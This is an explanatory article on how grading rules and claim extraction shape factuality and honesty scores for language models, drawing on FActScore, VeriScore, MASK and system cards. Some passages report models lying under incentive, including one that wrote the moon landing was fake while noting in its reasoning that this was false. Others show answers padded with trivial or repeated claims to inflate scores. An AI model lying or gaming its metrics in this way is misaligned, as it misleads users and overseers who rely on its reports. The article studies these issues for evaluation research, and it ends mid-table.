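# How grading rules for multi-part claims change measured AI honesty

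## What is a multi-part claim, and how can one be graded?

A multi-part claim is a statement or answer that asserts several things, each of which could be true or false separately. Suppose someone asks a language model (a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that writes text in reply to a prompt) about a company. The model answers: "Two engineers founded the company in Oslo in 1998. Its shares trade publicly, and it employs 5,200 people." In this invented example, the company actually has 5,000 employees, and the rest of the answer is true.

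Long answers from language models are often like this, mostly right but with an error somewhere. To measure how truthful a model is, researchers need one score per answer, so they need an aggregation rule, which combines the verdicts on the parts into that score. Several rules are in use, and each seems sensible, but they give very different scores for the Oslo company example.

### Four ways to grade one answer

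The answer contains five atomic claims, which are the smallest statements that someone could check separately. They cover the founding year, the founding place, the founders, the public listing and the headcount. The verdict on a claim, v, is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.

All-or-nothing grading multiplies the verdicts, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Per-claim grading scores the answer by the share of its claims that are correct. Weighted grading gives each claim a weight w and scores the answer by the correct claims' share of the total weight. A reader who wants to sell payroll software to the company might give the headcount a weight of 3 and every other claim a weight of 1.

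Precision-tolerant grading accepts a number close enough to the truth. If the answer states x, the true value is t and the tolerance is τ, then v = 1 whenever |x − t| / t ≤ τ. The stated headcount is 200 above the true value of 5,000, an error of 4%, so it is accepted under a 5% tolerance.

| Rule | Formula | Exact headcount required | 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ | 0 | 1 |
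| Per-claim | (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n | 4/5 = 0.80 | 1 |
| Weighted | (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) | 4/7 = 0.57 | 1 |

The same words about the same company score anywhere from 0 to 1.

Tolerance has its own column because it determines the verdict on each part, while all-or-nothing, per-claim and weighted grading combine those verdicts. Every evaluator therefore chooses both a tolerance and a way to combine verdicts. An evaluator who has never thought about tolerance has either set it to zero or left it to whoever does the judging, who may or may not accept 5,200 after reading "about 5,000 employees" on a web page. With a tolerance of 3%, the scores would again be 0, 0.80 and 0.57. Some graders also give partial credit for a near miss, in which case v can take any value between 0 and 1.

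### Splitting and verifying

For one company, a person can do all this by hand. For thousands of answers, evaluators use a pipeline, usually with language models doing most of the work:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims. "It employs 5,200 people" becomes "The company employs 5,200 people", with the company's name filled in, because nobody can look up a claim about "it".
2. Find evidence for each claim, in Wikipedia or through a web search.
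3. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. Aggregate the verdicts.

The method in its current form comes from *FActScore* (2023), by Min, Krishna and colleagues. Its basic steps have stayed much the same since then, but the details vary. For example, Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, describe a version that estimates a probability for each claim from all the retrieved passages together and labels the claim true if the probability is above 0.5. The idea of cutting text into small units is older than *FActScore*, and Min and colleagues compare their atomic facts to the "content units" that Nenkova and Passonneau proposed for summarization in 2004.

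They objected to all-or-nothing grading. In their sample, ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. Their opening example compares two machine-written biographies of the actress Bridget Moynahan. Wikipedia supports two thirds of the facts in one and a tenth of the facts in the other. The strictest earlier approach would give both biographies 0 despite this difference.

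So they scored each answer by its factual precision:

P = S / T

where S is the number of claims that the evidence supports and T is the number of all claims in the answer. This is per-claim grading, with "supported by the chosen source" in place of "true". A model's FActScore is the average of P over the prompts it answers, leaving out those it declines. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Human annotators split the texts into facts, and other annotators checked the facts against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. An automated version came within 2 percentage points of the human scores, and it made the method cheap enough to spread. The scores themselves are history. O'Connor (2025), in *Factuality*, a set of university lecture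 slides, marks them as "circa 2023" and adds that models now do much better.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions roughly hold there. Equal weighting does mean, though, that the Oslo company's headcount affects its FActScore as much as its city does.

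Two successors extended the method beyond biographies. Wei and colleagues published SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in 2024. It rewrites vague claims so that they stand alone, discards those that look irrelevant and checks the rest through Google Search. VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer introduced in *VERISCORE* (2024), extracts only claims that someone could plausibly verify, so that advice, opinions and fiction do not count against a model. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5.

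A VeriScore claim can be larger than an atomic one. Song and colleagues treat "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as a single claim with three parts, and they count it as supported only if all three parts are. Per-claim grading can therefore include all-or-nothing grading of a claim's parts, and the score depends on how the extractor divides the text into claims.

Their data also show that unsupported claims were rarely shown to be false. When human annotators compared 320 claims with search results, they found 55% supported and only 2.8% contradicted. Nearly all the rest were inconclusive, typically because the claim was too vague or because no search result mentioned some part of it. Song and colleagues then merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into one category, which simplifies the judging but means that a low score can reflect thin search results as well as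 the model's errors.

Factual precision has an obvious hole. A model that answered only "The company is in Oslo" would score a perfect 1. SAFE and VeriScore close the hole with F1@K, which also counts recall, a measure of whether the answer says enough. K is the number of supported claims that earns full recall:

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

This is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two. The Oslo answer has S = 4 and T = 5, so P = 0.80. With K = 5, recall and F1@K are also 0.80. With K = 10, recall drops to 0.40 and F1@K to 0.53, while the one-claim answer has an F1@K of 0.18.

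Someone has to choose K, and the choice affects the score. Wei and colleagues based theirs on the length of answer that people prefer. *HalluLens* (2025) gives GPT-4 Turbo's score as 95.0 out of 100 with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178. Song and colleagues instead set K to the median number of claims across the responses they had collected in each domain, so a model's score depends partly on which other models are in the test.

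### Truth and honesty

Everything so far compares an answer with evidence about the world. What the model believed does not enter into any of the formulas. Yet people routinely describe the resulting scores as measures of honesty, which is a different property. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, put the difference in two lines:

Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.

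Honest: for every statement S, if the system states S, then it believes S.

If the model took the figure of 5,200 from an outdated page and has no reason to doubt it, the false headcount is an honest error, because the model stated what it believed.

In the opposite case, a speaker misleads without saying anything false. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) borrows an example from Coleman and Kay (1981). John has recently started going out with Mary, and he asks her whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Her answer would score 1 under every rule in the table, and it meets the one-line definition of honesty above because she believed what she said. To count her answer as dishonest, the definition would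 have to add that an honest speaker avoids creating beliefs the speaker thinks are false. Evans and colleagues include this requirement in a wider standard they call broad truthfulness, which they set aside as too vague to enforce. Of the 50 benchmarks surveyed in *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), all test for fabricated content, but only three touch on true statements that mislead.

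Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that most reported honesty scores measure whether a model's answers are true, and they offer an alternative. They ask a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They also give it a prompt with some incentive to say otherwise, such as a request to write a press statement. If the statement contradicts the belief, the model has lied, whether or not the belief was correct. This test covers only outright falsehoods, so Mary would pass.

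Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60). A truth score presented as an honesty score would therefore have made the larger models look more honest, when they were mainly more knowledgeable.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, reports both kinds of score under "Honesty and hallucinations". On a quiz of factual questions, Mythos 5.1 had a net score (correct minus incorrect answers) of 0.57, just below Claude Mythos 5 and ahead of every other Claude model. The quiz score would not have predicted its result on MASK, where it was less honest than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt called for it, the model would write that the moon landing was fake, while writing in its reasoning that this was false.

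The aggregation rules work the same way whichever property is graded. An evaluator can grade sincerity by setting v = 1 when a claim matches the model's belief instead of the evidence, then combining the verdicts as before. If the model believes all five of its claims about the Oslo company, it scores 1 for sincerity under every rule, but still 0, 0.80 or 0.57 for truth, depending on the rule, when the headcount must be exact. If it believes that the headcount is 5,000 but writes 5,200 to impress an investor, its truth scores do not change and its sincerity scores fall to match them.

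### Probabilities and rewards

A model can also give a probability for a claim instead of asserting it. The usual grade is then the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. Lower scores are better. A model that gives a 70% chance that the Oslo company will open a second office next year scores 0.09 if the office opens and 0.49 if it does not.

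The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define this as a rule under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually hold. A forecaster who believes the 70% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting it and a worse 0.25 from exaggerating to 90%. This gives the forecaster a reason to be honest, which is unusual for a grade computed only from what happened in the world.

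Any of these scores can also serve as a training reward. The model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) re-ran five methods that train models to be more factual. One of them, FLAME, ranks answers to factual questions by their factual precision, S / T. Another, FactAlign, labels an answer as desirable when its F1@100 is above the model's own average. The choice of grading rule then shapes what the model learns to write. If an exact headcount is required, the Oslo answer would receive a reward of 0 under all-or-nothing grading and 0.80 under per-claim grading.

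## How much does the score change with the rule?

Because of one wrong headcount, the Oslo company's profile lost a fifth of its score under per-claim grading and all of it under all-or-nothing grading. Over a large set of answers, the two rules can give scores that are 90 points apart or exactly the same. The gap depends on how many claims each answer makes and whether the errors are spread over many answers or concentrated in a few.

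### If errors are independent

Suppose an answer makes n claims, each is true with probability p, and knowing that one claim is false tells you nothing about the others. The expected per-claim score is p, however long the answer is. All-or-nothing grading needs every claim to be true, and the probabilities of independent events multiply:

P(whole answer correct) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

| Claims in the answer | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
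|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

So a model that gets 95% of its claims right gets only 36% of its 20-claim answers entirely right. If it improves to 99%, its per-claim score rises by 4 points and its all-or-nothing score by 46.

When errors are rare, the all-or-nothing score pⁿ is close to e^(−n(1 − p)), where n(1 − p) is the average number of errors per answer. An answer with twenty claims and a 5% error rate has one error on average, and e^(−1) is 0.37, close to the exact score of 0.36. The all-or-nothing score therefore depends on the number of errors per answer, while the per-claim score depends only on the error rate per claim. A model can raise its all-or-nothing score by making fewer claims, even if those claims are no more accurate.

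### Why errors are not independent

Now take 100 company profiles with 10 claims each, and let 100 of the 1,000 claims be false. The per-claim score is 90%. The all-or-nothing score could be almost anything up to that:

| Where the 100 errors are | Per-claim | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One in every profile | 90% | 0% |
| Scattered independently | 90% | about 35% |
| All in 10 profiles, which are wrong throughout | 90% | 90% |

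Both extremes have plausible causes. A model whose headcounts are all out of date would make one error in every profile. A model that confuses a company with another of the same name would get the founders, the city and the year wrong in that profile, but might make no errors in the others.

When every answer contains n claims, the share of answers with at least one error is between the claim error rate q and n × q (or 100%, if that is smaller). Assuming that errors are independent gives one value in this range.

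Errors can cluster even without a mix-up of names, because some subjects are harder than others. Suppose half the profiles are about famous companies, where the model is always right, and half are about obscure ones, where each claim has an independent 80% chance of being true. On average, 90% of claims are still true, but 55% of the profiles are fully correct, instead of the 35% that pⁿ gives. Since most test sets mix easy and hard questions, pⁿ will usually underestimate all-or-nothing scores.

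### Two error rates from the same answers

Developers rarely publish both kinds of score for the same answers, but OpenAI did in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied its GPT-5 models. OpenAI had models answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. A language model with web access then checked the answers for factual errors. The test covered two new models, gpt-5-thinking (which reasons at length before it answers) and the faster gpt-5-main, along with their respective predecessors, o3 and GPT-4o.

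The first three columns of figures below come from OpenAI's chart. The last column, calculated from them, is the share of responses that would contain at least one error of any size if errors were independent.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response | Responses with any error, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
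| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

For gpt-5-thinking, 7.2 correct claims per response and a 4.5% error rate imply about 7.5 claims per response. If errors were independent, 29% of responses would contain at least one (1 − 0.955^7.5). The published figure is 4.8%, a sixth of that. Uneven response lengths explain little of the difference. If half the responses had 2 claims and half had 13, the prediction would still be 27%.

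The rest must come from two other sources. One is clustering. The other is the word "major". OpenAI counts minor and major errors in the claim rate but only major ones in the response rate, so a response with three small mistakes passes. (This is a crude form of importance weighting, with a weight of zero for minor errors.)

The published figures are not enough to determine how much each contributes. If errors were independent, about one in seven would have to be major to produce 4.8%. If half of all errors were major, the responses containing them would need to average three or four major errors each. If every error were major, the 34 errors per 100 responses would have to fit into about five responses, with seven in each. Those responses would be wrong almost from start to finish unless they were unusually long, so the filter for major errors probably accounts for a good part of the difference.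 OpenAI could settle this by publishing the share of responses with any error.

The ranking of o3 and GPT-4o also changes with the measure. o3 is slightly more accurate by claims (12.7% incorrect against 12.9%) but slightly less accurate by responses (22.0% against 20.6%). This is to be expected, because o3 makes about 8.8 claims per response and GPT-4o about 7.8, so o3 makes more errors per response despite its lower error rate per claim.

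Still, the reversal could be noise. The card gives no sample size or margin of error for these rates. If the models were tested on separate random samples of prompts, distinguishing 22.0% from 20.6% at the usual 95% level would take roughly 6,600 responses per model, and distinguishing 12.7% from 12.9% would take over 200,000 claims per model. Giving both models the same prompts could reduce these numbers, but the clustering of claims within responses would increase the number of claims needed.

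The difference between gpt-5-main and GPT-4o is much larger. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-main has a 26% lower rate of incorrect claims and 44% fewer responses with a major error. Part of the extra improvement comes from gpt-5-main making fewer claims per response, about 6.5 compared with GPT-4o's 7.8. If errors were independent and the same share of them were major for both models, responses with a major error would have fallen by about 35%. The larger reported drop suggests that gpt-5-main's errors were less often major, more concentrated in the same responses, or both.

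The grader is another source of uncertainty. When humans checked the claims it had extracted, they agreed with its factuality judgments 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that the humans had missed. This is better evidence that the grader misses few errors than that it raises few false alarms. All-or-nothing grading is especially sensitive to false alarms because one is enough to fail an answer. A grader that wrongly rejects just 1% of true claims will fail 9.6% of perfect 10-claim answers. Counting only major errors prevents these failures when the false alarms are about minor details.

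### The same model, four months later

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported the same two measures for GPT-5.2 and its predecessors. The values appear only in charts. Aigazine, a news site, gives them as follows, shown here below the August figures for GPT-5 Thinking:

| Model | Published | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
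| GPT-5 Thinking | December 2025 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | December 2025 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Aigazine is a weak source, but OpenAI's own launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), supports its numbers. The post lists "ChatGPT answers without errors" at 91.2% for GPT-5.1 Thinking with search, which leaves exactly 8.8% with errors. It lists 93.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which leaves 6.1%, close to Aigazine's 5.8%.

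The 8.8% suggests that the launch post and the card report the same measurement. If so, the post's "answers without errors" are answers without major errors. Someone who read only the post would think that 94% of the answers were entirely correct.

GPT-5 Thinking's claim error rate fell by three quarters between the two cards, while its response error rate rose by half. Both cards describe almost the same method, with representative prompts, a grading model with web access, and a response error rate that counts only major errors. OpenAI says that comparison values come from the latest versions of earlier models and "may vary slightly" from the values at launch, but that does not explain such large changes in opposite directions.

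A response with a major error contains at least one incorrect claim, so the response error rate cannot exceed the claim error rate multiplied by the average number of claims per response. In December, 7.3% divided by 1.1% is 6.6, so the responses must have averaged at least 6.6 claims. If they still averaged 7.5, nearly every error must have been major and the only one in its response, which is hard to reconcile with August, when the two rates were almost equal. More likely, OpenAI changed the prompts, the threshold for "major" or the way the grader splits a response, or the responses got longer. For example, if the grader found 30 claims per response instead of 7.5, the claim error rate could fall to 1.1% while the number of errors per response stayed the same.

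A reader who compared the 4.5% from August with the 0.8% from December would conclude that errors fell by more than 80% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Within the December card, the reduction is 27% when counted by claim and 21% when counted by response.

### Prompts that users flagged

OpenAI's later tests deliberately use harder prompts. OpenAI compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. By contrast, gpt-5-main's improvement looked larger when measured by response than by claim.

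The difficulty of the prompts may explain the switch. When a typical response contains several errors, removing a third of them usually leaves at least one, so the response still fails. If errors are independent, a fall from 1.5 errors per response to 1.0 would lower the failure rate by close to the published 18%. When errors are rare, most failing responses contain only one, so removing an error usually makes the response pass. All-or-nothing grading thus understates progress on hard prompts, at least for readers who can use an answer that is mostly right.

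OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops both the claim rate and the "major" filter. It again uses conversations that users flagged, and it reports how often a response contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged error. According to the card, these rates should be much higher than in ordinary use, so they do not continue either series from 2025. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card from October, also covers only user-flagged cases.

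OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores on an "internal hallucination benchmark" of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores probably measure something different from the 4.5% and 12.7% of incorrect claims for gpt-5-thinking and o3, although the numbers are similar. Elsewhere, the announcement describes a test of false statements that a model makes about its own capabilities, on which Astra did about three times better than Sol. The benchmark scores differ by about the same ratio, so they may come from that test.

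*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed Astra's rate from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and had changed it back by the following evening. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card did not state the number of test items.

### Averaging over claims or over answers

Even "the share of correct claims" can mean two things when answers contain different numbers of claims. An evaluator can divide the total number of correct claims by the total number of claims, or calculate the share for each answer and average those shares.

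| Answer | Claims | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Medium | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Long | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Pooled over claims | 50 | 28 | 56% |
| Averaged over answers | | | 75% |

All-or-nothing grading would give these three answers 33%. The two per-claim averages differ because the long answer supplies 80% of the claims but is only one answer in three. In general:

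pooled score = average share + cov(T, P) / mean(T)

where T is the number of claims in an answer, P is the share that are correct, and cov is their covariance, which is negative when longer answers tend to be less accurate. If length and accuracy are unrelated, the two averages agree.

FActScore scores each answer and averages the results. The December card describes its claim rate as a percentage of "claims across responses", which sounds like pooling the claims from all answers. A pooled score shows how far to trust a claim picked at random from everything the model wrote, while an average over answers shows how accurate a typical answer is. A few very long answers can dominate a pooled score. In an average over answers, each claim in a two-claim answer counts twenty times as much as one in a forty-claim answer.

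### Margins of error

Clustering also affects how much anyone can conclude from a per-claim score. A thousand claims look like a large sample, but if they come from 100 answers, and claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, they carry less information than a thousand unrelated claims. For N answers of n claims each, the standard error of the per-claim score is

√(p(1 − p) / (N × n)) × √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

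where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts on two claims in the same answer. For the 100 company profiles, with a score of 90%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 points if ρ = 0. It grows to 3.6 points if ρ = 0.3, and to 5.9 if every profile is entirely right or entirely wrong. In that last case there are really only 100 observations.

Correlation between claims can change the conclusion of a comparison. Suppose a second model scores 93% on another 100 profiles. If the evaluator treats the claims as independent, the margin of error on the difference is 2.4 points, and the second model appears to be better. With ρ = 0.3, the margin is 4.7 points, and the 3-point lead could easily be chance.

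Evaluators can avoid the mistake without estimating ρ by using a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and records how much the score varies. They should draw whole answers, so that each answer's claims stay together, or whole questions if the model answered each question several times. OpenAI acknowledges a related limitation in its tests of dangerous capabilities, where it resamples a model's attempts at each problem but not the problems themselves. It warns that this can make the intervals "overly tight" for very small datasets.

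## Who decides how many claims an answer contains?

The calculations so far took the number of claims in an answer as given. In practice, that number depends on the extractor that splits the answer into claims.

The first sentence of the Oslo answer, "Two engineers founded the company in Oslo in 1998," counted as three claims earlier. An extractor could also treat it as one claim, since it describes a single event, or split it further by separating the number of founders from their profession. The rest of the answer still makes one true claim, about the public listing, and one false claim, about the headcount.

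| Claims in the first sentence | Claims in the answer | Per-claim score |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the founding | 3 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 3: founders, place, year | 5 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 4: number of founders, profession, place, year | 6 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

Because the whole sentence is true, splitting it more finely adds only correct claims and dilutes the one error. Finer splitting can also lower a score. Suppose the sentence had the right headcount but the wrong city and year, and the answer's other two claims were true. If the sentence counted as one false claim, the answer would score 2/3, or 0.67. If it were split into three claims, two of them false, the answer would score 3/5, or 0.60. In general, if S of an answer's T claims are true, splitting a false claim into k parts, f of them false, changes the score from S/T to (S + k − f)/(T + k − 1).

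All-or-nothing grading of the whole answer avoids this problem, because one false part gives a score of 0 however finely the extractor splits.

Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban." This splits into one claim per state, but an extractor could go on to extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists".

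Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured how the method of splitting text into claims affects the score. They took biographies of 500 people from each of 12 language models and ran seven claim extractors on them. Depending on the extractor, the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average FActScore from 24.1% to 35.3%. Most of the spread in scores came from one poor extractor, which relied on grammatical parsing and turned a mention of "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil". The other six gave scores between 33.0% and 35.3%, and the extractors that produced the fewest and the most claims both gave 33.0%.

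Those averages are equal, but individual models' scores moved in opposite directions. Going from the coarsest extractor to the finest raised the score of Alpaca 13B, a small model, by 3.8 points and lowered GPT-4's by 3.7, so GPT-4's lead over Alpaca 13B shrank from 19.7 points to 12.2. InstructGPT and Alpaca 65B swapped places in the ranking. FActScore's penalty for short answers may explain part of this, because it depends on the claim count and the Alpaca biographies were short.

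### What counts as a claim, and how much context it needs

An extractor also has to decide which statements anyone could check. Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson built at Microsoft Research, does this before it splits anything. It works through an answer sentence by sentence, using a language model at each of three stages:

1. Selection removes sentences, or parts of sentences, that nobody could verify.
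2. Disambiguation looks for wording with more than one meaning. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that each company did both or that each did one. If the context does not settle the meaning, Claimify discards the sentence.
3. Decomposition splits what remains into claims that stand alone.

Metropolitansky and Larson judge extractors by three criteria. Entailment means that if the text is true, the claims must be true. Coverage means the claims include the checkable information and leave out the rest. Decontextualization means each claim carries enough context for a fact-checker to reach the right verdict. They compared four extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, running all of them with GPT-4o. DnD, the only one not yet discussed, splits sentences and adds context in a single step.

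| Extractor | Claims | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details included | Uncheckable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

DnD found almost four times as many claims as VeriScore in the same answers. About one in nine of DnD's claims did not follow from the text, so a model could lose points for things it never wrote. VeriScore rarely made this mistake but missed 44% of the checkable details, and any errors in those details would have gone unnoticed. Claimify best balanced accuracy and coverage, although its developers also designed the test. They checked a sample of the coverage labels by hand and agreed with 97%.

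Context is harder to judge by eye. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a fact-checker might find that he opposes regulating AI and mark the claim false. So they tested how often verdicts depend on the amount of context in a claim. They wrote a version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. With Google Search, the verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and 13.0% of DnD's, with SAFE and VeriScore in between.

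But each added detail is another way for a claim to fail. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives this example: "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." VeriScore treats the sentence as one claim, so a wrong year would reduce the score to 0. The paper's method, also called TriQua, keeps the context together for the search but scores the population, the date and the exclusion separately, so a wrong year would reduce the score only to 2/3.

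On 157 biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore, when both used the same large model. The improvement is small, and the human scores were shares of atomic facts, which favors a method that splits answers into smaller claims.

### Repeated and trivial claims

Most extractors work on one sentence at a time and do not check whether an earlier sentence made the same claim. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden could write "Biden is a human" ten times and get a perfect score for factual precision.

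Repeating a correct claim can also raise precision. If the Oslo answer repeated in five more wordings that the company started in Oslo, its precision would rise from 4/5 to 9/10. F1@K would not prevent this, because it counts repeated claims toward recall too. With K = 10, the score would rise from 0.53 to 0.90.

Repetition also happens without any intent to cheat. Amatya and colleagues found VeriScore counting "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as two supported claims about the same woman. VeriScore also accepted bare song titles as claims and credited filler claims, which are true but do not address the question.

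Jiang and colleagues' remedy, Core, selects a set of distinct and informative claims before anyone checks them. Let x = 1 if Core keeps a claim and 0 if it does not, and let w be the claim's weight. Core chooses the set that

maximizes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i implies claim j or the reverse.

The constraint means that Core never keeps two versions of the same claim. (Another constraint limits how many of the selected claims may fail to follow from the text.) The weight measures how surprising a claim is to someone who knows only obvious facts about the subject, such as "X is a person" or "X breathes":

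w = −log P(claim | obvious facts)

With natural logarithms, a claim that is 99% likely given the obvious facts has a weight of 0.01, and one that is 5% likely has a weight of 3.0. Core drops claims that follow directly from the obvious facts, so "Biden is a human" does not count. The weights only determine which claims stay, and each remaining claim counts equally toward factual precision.

Core also handles answers that assert every possibility. If an answer says that a coin landed both heads and tails, an ordinary extractor splits this into one true claim and one false one, for a score of 50%. Core can instead keep the combined claim, which is false and scores 0.

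To test Core, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

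Without Core, GPT-2 scored 28 points higher than the normal Mistral biographies, even though its output contained almost no information. The normal biographies scored well above GPT-2 once Core was applied.

Core also lowers the scores of ordinary answers, by 4 points for these biographies and by 12 for answers to medical questions. Some of the drop may be deserved, since ordinary answers also contain obvious and repeated statements, but some may come from mistakes by the models that judge whether one claim implies another, a limitation Jiang and colleagues acknowledge.

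### Measuring the same answers twice

Amatya and colleagues tested how much VeriScore's results depend on choices unrelated to the model being graded. They used answers from Llama 3.1 8B before and after training with each of the five methods they re-ran. When they scored the same answers twice, fewer than half of the answers had identical lists of claims both times.

The choice of K changed F1@K by more than 0.1. VeriScore takes K from the models in the test, so different sets of models gave values of K from 5 to 29 for biographies. Across these values, the untrained Llama's F1@K ranged from 0.442 to 0.331 on identical answers. The lowest K came from including five variants of a model that gives very short answers. The models' order on biographies stayed the same, so K matters most for comparisons between studies. In a related check, however, raising K from 20 to 23 eliminated one model's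 statistically significant lead.

An answer with no claims needs a separate scoring rule, since S/T would be 0/0. Amatya and colleagues gave such answers a precision of 0. One model often answered general questions in a single word, and its average precision was 10.1%. Excluding the answers without claims raised that average to 78.1%.

The source of evidence made an even larger difference to full-length answers. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points (from 35.1% to 14.0% for the untrained model). Two of the trained models also moved from below the untrained one to above it in the ranking. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported.

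Two of the researchers also labeled 300 claims by hand, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). VeriScore's label matched theirs on 84% of the claims they agreed on (kappa 0.65). Both thought 24 of the 300 were not claims at all.

Where the two researchers agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If those rates held for all the biographies, a reported precision of 35% would correspond to a true figure of about 57% (0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35). This is a rough estimate, because the sample was not representative and the rates leave out claims on which the researchers disagreed. But the correction is three times the largest difference between any two models that wrote full-length biographies.

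### When splitting helps a judge

Splitting also takes a lot of time and computation. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that VeriScore needs about 60 calls to models or search engines, or around 100 seconds, for an average answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims. A judge could instead read the whole answer and give one verdict.

Zhang (2026) compared these approaches in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*. A language model received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. Depending on the method, it split the candidate into claims, judged the candidate as a whole using a short list of criteria, split the reference and checked whether the candidate covered each part, or split both.

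Each of three datasets supplied 200 questions with two candidates per question, one of them a copy of the reference. In TruthfulQA, the other candidate was a wrong answer, typically a common misconception. In ASQA, which has ambiguous questions with several valid answers, and QAMPARI, which has questions that call for a list, it contained only half of the reference's answers. The correct label for it was "partially supported". Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct label this often:

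| Dataset | Flaw in the second candidate | Split candidate | Judge as a whole | Split reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | False | 97.5% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
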